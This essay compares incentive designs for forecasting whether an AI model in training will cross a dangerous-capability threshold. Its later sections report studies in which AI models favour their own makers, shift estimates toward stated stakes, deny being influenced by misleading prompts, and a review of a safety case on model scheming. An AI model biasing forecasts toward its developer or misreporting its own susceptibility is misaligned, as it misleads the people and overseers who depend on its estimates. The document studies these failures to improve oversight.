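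### Markets that settle on their own price

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays people according to its own final forecast. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a new probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. It pays everyone except the last few for moving the forecast closer to the final one, using the same logarithmic formula as Hanson's market maker. The last few receive a flat fee.

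Suppose *b* in Hanson's formula is 100, and a colleague moves the forecast from 20% to 40%. She earns about $20 if the market closes at 50% and loses about $9 if it closes at 20%.

Without the flat fee, a forecaster could mislead the person who sets her pay. If only one person forecast after her, that person would learn from her forecast, so she could gain by exaggerating. When several later forecasters bring their own evidence, she has less influence on the final forecast, which becomes a reasonable stand-in for the truth. If each person has an independent clue that is right 70% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula requires six later forecasters.

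Forty colleagues are too few for this market to work reliably. If the draw after each forecast has a 1-in-40 chance of closing the market, there is a 14% chance that it closes within six forecasts, in which case nobody earns anything for accuracy. There is also a 36% chance that it is still open after all forty have taken part.

The proof that people will forecast honestly assumes that they start with the same opinion and have independent evidence. In an office where people who sit near each other share opinions, as at Google, later forecasters may only repeat earlier forecasts. The design pays nothing if everyone gives the same number, because nobody has moved the forecast. But staff who want an on-time launch would give up a small payment to keep the forecast low. A colleague who raised it after seeing a bad test result would lose money if the others pushed it back down.

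Srinivasan and colleagues present no experiment, but Lehmann describes two tests of similar markets. In one, play-money traders estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and markets that settled on their own price were as accurate as ordinary ones. However, so many participants failed the comprehension check that they may not have noticed the difference between the two kinds of market. The other test had only 78 participants. Its self-settling markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one, and were no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

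For some hidden problems, the manager could pay for evidence instead of opinions. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market in which participants submit evidence and an AI system judges it to resolve questions such as how well a language model performs. A colleague who thinks a model will help with a dangerous task could submit an example of it doing so, which others can check even if everyone else wants the launch. This method can't be used to forecast the chance of an epidemic, because no such example can settle that question.

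### Early outcomes that stand in for late ones

A company could pay forecasters for accuracy in the usual way if they forecast an early result that tracks the risk. The manager might ask them to predict next quarter's score on a hacking test, or how many times staff will have to stop an AI agent from doing something forbidden.

A method called choice-matching links a distant question to one that resolves sooner. Lehmann's example asks what share of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100, and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Each person is scored on their milestone forecast and also receives part of the average score of those who gave the same answer about 2100. A fusion skeptic expects other skeptics to forecast the milestone best, so she expects to score highest by answering the 2100 question honestly.

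The method depends on people seeing the two questions as linked. In a Warsaw study, researchers paired support for new solar panels with donations to reforestation. Only 54% of respondents thought the two went together, and 25% thought supporters of one would give less to the other. The manager should ask her colleagues about the link before she relies on it.

Near misses are useful substitutes for incidents because they are more common. Suppose that one near miss in twenty turns into a serious incident. A 1% risk of an incident per launch then means a 20% chance of a near miss, and a 0.1% risk means 2%. The manager could tell the two risks apart with about 15 launches instead of 300. But this depends on the one-in-twenty figure, which she can't check without seeing some incidents. A new kind of failure might also cause an incident without any near misses first.

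Someone choosing an early substitute for a late outcome can test it on past cases that weren't used to choose it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) does this for the performance of AI models. On held-out reasoning tests, its best early measure ranked models with a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for the usual measure, how well a model predicts text. An AI developer could similarly check whether last year's hacking scores predicted which models caused trouble after release. The developer has no past catastrophes to test against, so the evidence would cover only smaller harms.

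For the rest, the manager can ask forecasters how much the early result would change their minds. Suppose a specialist says there is a 30% chance of a high hacking score, and that the risk of a major attack would be 8% after a high score and 1% after a low one. Her overall estimate of the risk should then be 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 1%, or 3.1%. If she says 10%, her answers contradict each other, and the manager can ask why. If she had said 3% after either score, the score would be useless as a substitute. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk study gave answers of this kind.

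Paying on a substitute can also make it a worse measure of the risk. If bonuses depend on a low count of near misses, people may stop reporting them. The count may also rise just because the company has more users. The manager could divide the count by usage, and stage a few near misses each quarter to see what share staff report.

### Questions that depend on a decision

Paying forecasters for accuracy can penalize people whose warnings prevent harm. Suppose a specialist says there is a 40% chance of a serious incident, and the company adds a safeguard that prevents it. Her Brier score is 0.16, which is worse than the 0.0025 of an engineer who said 5%. The obvious fix is to ask a conditional question, such as "If we launch without safeguard X, will a serious incident happen within six months?" The manager scores the forecasts only if the company launches without the safeguard, and otherwise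 cancels the question.

If she then asks the same question about launching with the safeguard, it would be a mistake to treat the difference between the two answers as the safeguard's effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of a pandemic mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander admitted that he had somehow missed this argument against conditional prediction markets.

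The same thing can happen with a launch. Suppose half of all models are mild and half are dangerous, and the safety team privately tests each one. The company then adds the safeguard to 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the mild ones.

| | Incident risk, mild model | Incident risk, dangerous model | Average if the company chose at random | What a conditional forecast should say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
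| Without the safeguard | 2% | 20% | 11% | 3.8% |
| With the safeguard | 1% | 5% | 3% | 4.6% |

The safeguard at least halves the risk for both kinds of model. But honest, well-calibrated forecasters should say that launches with it are riskier than launches without it, because it is mostly used on dangerous models. An executive who took the last column to show what the safeguard does would drop the safeguard.

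The gap arises because the safety team knows things the forecasters don't. If the manager shows the forecasters the test results before they answer, they learn nothing new from the company's choice, and the two conditional forecasts differ only by the effect of the safeguard. If she has to keep some results secret, she should at least ask separately about models that passed and models that failed.

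Another problem arises when the forecast itself drives the decision. Suppose the specialist believes 30%, and a forecast that high makes the company add the safeguard 95% of the time. The manager will then score her answer only 5% of the time, so with *k* at $100 her accuracy payment is worth no more than one with *k* at $5 that is always scored. Her expected pay for accuracy therefore falls as her colleagues trust her warnings more. The company might also ignore her warning only after learning something reassuring, in which case her best conditional forecast is below 30%.

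Srinivasan and colleagues note that markets meant to guide decisions need some randomness, so that every option has a chance of being chosen. If the company ignored the forecasts in one launch in twenty, chosen at random, the manager could give those cases twenty times the usual weight in scoring. Ignoring the forecasts would be reckless for a safeguard against epidemics, but it may be acceptable for a filter against minor misuse or for a trial with a few hundred users.

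For dangerous cases, Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to suppose that the policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same, so nobody has to guess why the government acted. The manager could ask her colleagues to suppose that the company removed the safeguard tomorrow for no reason. Nobody will ever observe that launch, so she would have to pay by reciprocal scoring, with a panel she trusts.

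## Incentive designs for AI developers compared

Suppose the manager asks her forty colleagues whether the model in training will cross the capability threshold within three months, judged by a named test on a fixed date. If it does, the company must strengthen its security before launch. Starting the security work now would cost $2 million and take people off the launch. If the company waits and the model then crosses the threshold, the delay will cost $10 million. Starting early is worth the money if the probability of crossing the threshold is above 20%.

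On average, her colleagues believe it is 30%. Twelve of them work on the launch and will each receive $5,000 if it happens on time. As in the earlier example, lowering the combined forecast from 100% to 0% would raise the chance of an on-time launch by 20 percentage points, so each point the forecast drops is worth $10 to each of the twelve. The amounts are invented to show which designs could produce a forecast on the wrong side of 20%.

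### A play-money market with a raffle

The manager gives each colleague 1,000 units of play currency and two paid hours to read the test results. They trade through Hanson's automated market maker, with *b* set at 1,000 units. At the end, she prints 42,000 raffle tickets for a $2,000 prize and gives people one for each unit they hold. She keeps the rest, so gambling doesn't improve anyone's chance of winning.

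The launch bonus is much larger than the raffle, though. Once the price reaches 30%, an engineer can push it down to 11% by staking all her units on "no". If she believes the probability is 30%, she loses 132 units on average, or about $6 in raffle chances, but the lower forecast is worth $190 to her.

A colleague without a bonus can undo the push by risking 240 units to win 1,000. Honest traders outnumber the launch team 28 to 12, so the launch team would run out of currency first. But the colleague expects to gain only about $6 and has to notice the opportunity. In the Manifold experiment, other traders reversed about a third of a much smaller push within a week, even in the busier markets. If the manager's colleagues reversed a third of this one, the price would be about 17%, and the company would wrongly put off the security work. A limit of 250 units per person on each question would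 prevent a single engineer from pushing the price below 23%.

An afternoon of reading that moves someone's forecast from 30% to either 10% or 50% is worth only about $5 in raffle tickets, so staff have to do most of their research in paid hours. At $200 an hour, two hours from each of forty people costs $16,000. Yagudin and colleagues write that markets take more attention than other methods because profits and losses are immediate. They also warn that trading divides staff into winners and losers, who start rooting for their own bets instead of the company.

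The worry that insider trading will scare off other traders matters less in an office market than on a public exchange, because everyone there is an insider and the company supplies the currency they are trying to win. But all forty traders can see the price, so any of them could leak it.

The best evidence for this design is Google's prediction market, which also used a raffle. Its forecasts were accurate about demand but not about deadlines. None of the published company markets covered a capability threshold.

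### An anonymous poll paid in cash

For a scored poll, the manager hires an administrator outside the company. Each colleague sends the administrator a probability and a short reason at the start and again every two weeks. After the test, the administrator pays each person $100 minus $100 times their average Brier score over the three months. The manager sees only the combined forecast and the reasons, with identifying details removed.

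Anonymity doesn't remove the incentive created by the launch bonus. Each engineer's answer makes up a fortieth of the average, so lowering it from 100% to 0% is worth $25 to her. Under the formula for career bias, she reports 12.5 points less than she believes. If all twelve engineers do this, the average falls from 30% to 26%, and the company still starts the work. The accuracy payments total about $3,200. Paying five times as much would cut the bias in the average to under one point but cost about $16,000.

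The twelve could also agree to say 0%. Each would give up only $9 on average, and the combined forecast would fall to 21%. The manager can protect herself by using the median, which would be about 25% if the other 28 answers are honest and typically within ten points of 30%.

The Good Judgment Project's team polls beat its market once the researchers weighted the answers, which supports polls in general. But its volunteers had no bonuses tied to the questions, and the studies of company markets did not compare anonymous and named trading. The claim that anonymity makes employees more honest therefore rests mostly on theory.

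### A public ranking

A ranking of forecasters requires only staff time. Employees forecast under their own names, the company publishes a table of their scores, and the best forecasters gain status.

People distort their forecasts because their names are attached. Suppose the research director wants an on-time launch, looking cooperative is worth $40 to anyone who lowers their answer from 100% to 0%, and people care about the ranking as much as they would about the poll's $100. The 28 colleagues without a bonus then lower their answers from 30% to 10%. The twelve engineers, who want both their bonus and to look cooperative, say 0%. The average is 7%, and the company puts off the work.

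If the manager publishes the scores but hides the forecasts, colleagues can still work out a forecast from the score on a single question. For example, a Brier score of 0.49 on an event that didn't happen means the forecast was 70%. An average over twenty questions hides the individual forecasts, but a company that asks eight questions a year would need two and a half years to collect them. Even then, the ranking can reward exaggerated forecasts, as any contest for first place can.

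Rankings do keep people interested, as Koch found, but its traders were forecasting outside events, so honesty cost them nothing at work.

### Outside forecasters under confidentiality

The manager could instead hire ten experienced forecasters, have them sign confidentiality agreements, and let them read the test results on the company's premises. Each forecasts alone, discusses the evidence with the others and then forecasts again. She pays them by the hour, plus a small amount for accuracy. Ten hours each at $200 an hour comes to $20,000. Similarly, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that a team of human superforecasters takes weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Yagudin and colleagues say that Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, can keep them confidential, and they consider the company expensive but consistent.

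A free public question isn't a substitute. Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) is about a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the summer of 2025 it had only one forecaster, whose estimate was later than June 2036.

None of the ten panelists has a launch bonus, but they may want the company to hire them again. A long contract signed in advance, with no renewal decision until after the test, would reduce that pressure. It is easier to influence a panel through what it reads, because an engineer who prepares the briefing can leave out the worst result without lying. The panel should be able to ask for any document, and the administrator should keep a list of the requests the company refused.

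Outside reviewers can find problems that developers miss or leave out. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that one of its models was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) point out that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken a developer's argument about its own model. Their review found substantive new concerns, which affected the safety case's scope.

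It is less certain whether outsiders forecast AI well. Google DeepMind hired eight superforecasters in 2024, mainly to predict when its models would reach thresholds in dangerous-capability tests. Schwarz told Collier that the best accuracy anyone achieves on questions about AI's future is not much better than chance. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI experts have done better than superforecasters on AI progress. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and found them about equally accurate overall, but those questions also covered climate, war and disease. A panel that includes both AI experts and superforecasters seems sensible.

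A panel can also compare options. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median specialist put the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% given more capable AI models, and at 0.4% if developers also added safeguards and governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Such a comparison is more useful to an executive than a single number, even from a panel that expected one of the AI abilities to arrive years later than it did.

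### AI forecasters

The last design replaces human forecasters with software. An AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that makes it search for evidence, split the question into parts and give a probability. Astral Codex Ten asked one whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave an answer of 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody will know whether these forecasts were right until 2040.

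Better evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running comparison of AI systems and people. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

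Good Judgment disputes this, though it has a commercial interest in doing so. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although they normally discuss and update their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on an extrapolation that grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment also points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so the model may have copied them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a similar concern, reporting that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, demonstrably beat the price they were given.

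Metaculus' FutureEval contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts because ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same new questions. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. The score in the table is 100 times the logarithm of a ratio, the probability the bots gave to what happened divided by the probability the professionals gave to it, so zero means a tie. The results come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

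| Season | Score of the ten best bots against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about a quarter of one percent, far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

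Other contests have also been close. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in Metaculus' summer cup, which was still running. De Neufville works with one of the companies that make the bots, but had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

The manager's question has no market price for an AI to copy, so she should look at how well AI forecasts without one. The best guide is its performance on ForecastBench's automatically generated questions, which cover things like stock prices and economic statistics. In July, seventeen AI systems ranked above the superforecasters on these questions, though the rankings were preliminary. The questions are fairly similar to predicting a test score from a series of earlier scores, but not to predicting whether the team will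 finish training on time.

AI forecasters have no bonus or career at stake, but the company that wants the launch may also have trained them. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues posed as a user considering an investment in an AI company and asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that its estimate was biased. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

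A model that shows no bias on one test may still show bias on another. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own makers' controversies more favorably than those of other companies. The study found no evidence of this bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. The bias was modest but consistent, with xAI's models scoring 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no loyalty) to 1 (total loyalty). OpenAI's models were therefore biased in discussing the news but not in forecasting the bubble.

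A model may also misjudge itself. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about which tasks it could do. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each denied that a misleading sentence in the prompt would change their answer to a question. It changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten. Overconfidence would make a model's forecast of its own test score too high, and loyalty to its maker could push the forecast either way. The manager can't tell in advance which effect would be larger.

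She can measure part of the bias, though, by borrowing Betley and colleagues' method:

1. She writes one prompt containing the test results, and freezes it before anyone runs it.
2. She makes a copy that differs only in naming a rival as the developer.
3. She runs each version 25 times and compares the averages. At $8 a run, this costs $400.
4. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, she drops that model or treats its number with suspicion.

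The prompt should not mention what depends on the answer. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. When a user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, most models' estimates shifted toward that side. A model that knows a high forecast will lead to more spending on security might also shift its forecast.

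If one person controls the prompt, they can easily manipulate the forecast. An engineer could run the forecaster ten times and report the lowest answer, or leave out a bad test result. A log of every run and document would make both easier to catch. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang et al., 2025) lists malicious attacks among the open problems for AI forecasters. It also notes that models often give inconsistent probabilities. For example, if a candidate is sure to lose, the probabilities of losing by April and after April should add up to 100%, but a model's answers often don't, so asking for both is a quick check.

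Using a rival's model to forecast would avoid bias in the company's favor, but it would send unpublished test results to a competitor. A model the company can download and run on its own machines avoids both problems, but it is only useful if it forecasts well enough.

### Rules for any of the designs

Managers should not be able to tell who gave which forecast, and hiding names is not enough to prevent this. If a manager sees the average of forty forecasts rise by 1.5 points just after one colleague updates, that colleague must have raised her forecast by 60 points. The administrator should publish the average only every two weeks, when many people have updated. A breakdown by team is safe only for large teams.

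Someone without a launch bonus should write the question, and another such person should rule on it. Collier has heard from Metaculus staff that writing good questions is their biggest bottleneck. Yagudin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a question about which party will control the US Senate. The writer has to decide how to count a 50–50 split, independents who side with a party, and senators who vote against their own. Whoever writes the manager's question must likewise decide which version counts if the team trains three, whether the model passes if it succeeds only with extra tools, and what happens if nobody runs the test. If a missed test voided the question, the launch team could cancel an awkward forecast by running the test late, so someone independent should run it.

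The people training the model should make forecasts about it, since they know the most, but the manager should look at their answers separately. If the launch team's average is 18% and everyone else's is 30%, either the team knows something reassuring or its bonus is biasing its forecasts. The written reasons may show which. In a market, the launch team could state probabilities without betting.

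Scores should stay out of performance reviews. Suppose one colleague's forecasts match the true probabilities and another's are typically ten percentage points off. Over eight questions, the worse forecaster has about a 38% chance of getting the better score, so a review would mostly reward luck. Giving managers the scores would also end forecasters' anonymity.

Finally, someone whom management can't overrule should receive the forecast at the same time as management. A board committee is the obvious choice, but an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement would be stronger. Managers who dislike the number then can't hide it by closing the market. The drawback is that a few more people could leak what they know or trade on it.

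### Objections and replies

Anonymity makes people less accountable. A colleague who must defend her forecast in a meeting may think harder about it, and people can use anonymous comments to attack a rival project. The poll keeps some accountability because the administrator still scores and pays each person. If people kept the same pseudonyms for years, others could also see whose reasons had held up. In a group of forty, though, people may recognize a colleague from her writing, so the administrator would have to either remove more detail, which could lose useful reasons, or risk revealing who wrote them.

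Cash could also reduce goodwill if staff who would have forecast for free start to see it as badly paid piecework. Yagudin and colleagues add that employees tend to see new rewards as a way of favoring insiders. Koch, which paid nothing, kept more of its traders than Google did with its raffle, but Koch had picked its traders by hand, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of payment. Accuracy prizes improved forecasts in Karger and colleagues' experiment, but those forecasters were strangers with no goodwill toward an employer to lose. Paying people for their time and keeping the accuracy payment small seems the safest compromise.

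Yagudin and colleagues warn that markets on schedules may become self-fulfilling or undermine managers, since a team that sees a 20% chance of finishing on time may stop trying. The threshold question has a different weakness, because everyone will soon learn that the security work starts at 20%. An engineer who believes 24% can then say 19% with almost no penalty. The company could instead release the $2 million in stages, with $400,000 for every ten points of probability up to 50%. Shading the forecast by five points would then hold back $200,000 of work instead of the full $2 million. The test result, which nobody can shade, should still decide whether the model launches.

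Company lawyers may dislike recording forecasts. If a company writes down a 30% chance that its model is dangerous, releases it, and someone gets hurt, plaintiffs could use the number in a lawsuit. How much it would hurt the company depends on the country and the case, but the risk gives executives a reason to prefer vague language. Forecasting test results instead of injuries makes the record less alarming, and noting what the company did about each forecast makes the record more useful to its defense. Companies may soon be unable to avoid numbers anyway, since OpenAI has committed to estimating probabilities of harm and European officials may require forecasts.

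The best-supported objection is that the company will ignore the forecast. Schwarz writes in Asterisk that Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions. In his other example, from June 2025, many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of US strikes on Iran's nuclear program. Prediction markets put the chance at 58% that week, and American bombers were already on their way.

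De Neufville thinks part of the trouble is giving people only a probability, because to make decisions they also need to know why something is likely and what would change it. The written reasons in the poll would help, and so would an AI forecaster that can answer follow-up questions for a few dollars. Before she spends anything, the manager can also check whether a forecast would affect the executives' decision by asking them to write down what they would do at 10%, 30% and 60%. If the three answers are the same, she should not take up her colleagues' time with a forecast.

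### The designs side by side

The dollar figures and biases below come from the example, where staff believe the probability is 30% and the company should act if it is above 20%. Even the most expensive design costs about 1% as much as the security work it would inform, so cost is a poor reason to choose one design over another.

| Design | Career bias | Effort | Openness to manipulation | Leak risk | Cost | Evidence |
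|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play-money market with raffle | One engineer can push the price to 11%; about 17% if colleagues undo a third of the push | Low from prizes; mostly from paid hours | High with few traders; lower with a limit per person | High: all forty see the price | About $18,000 | Moderate: Google's market was accurate on demand but optimistic about deadlines |
| Anonymous poll paid in cash | Average falls to 26% | Low from payments; mostly from paid hours | Moderate: collusion gives an average of 21% or a median of about 25% | Moderate: few see the result, but the administrator holds the names | About $19,000 | Good for polls, weak for anonymity at work |
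| Public ranking | Average falls to 7% if the boss sees names | Good among people who enjoy it | High: favors pleasing the boss and exaggeration | High: staff see each other's forecasts or scores | About $16,000 | Moderate for accuracy, but mostly where forecasters had no stake |
| Outside panel | No launch bonus, but may want repeat work | High: professionals paid by the hour | Moderate: the company chooses what they read | Moderate: ten outsiders under contract | About $20,000 | Good on world events, mixed on AI progress |
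| AI forecasters | No career, but some models favor their maker | High: hundreds of sources in minutes | High if one person controls the prompt; lower with a log | Low in-house; high with a rival's model | $400 plus a day or two of staff time | Strong on public questions, little on internal ones |
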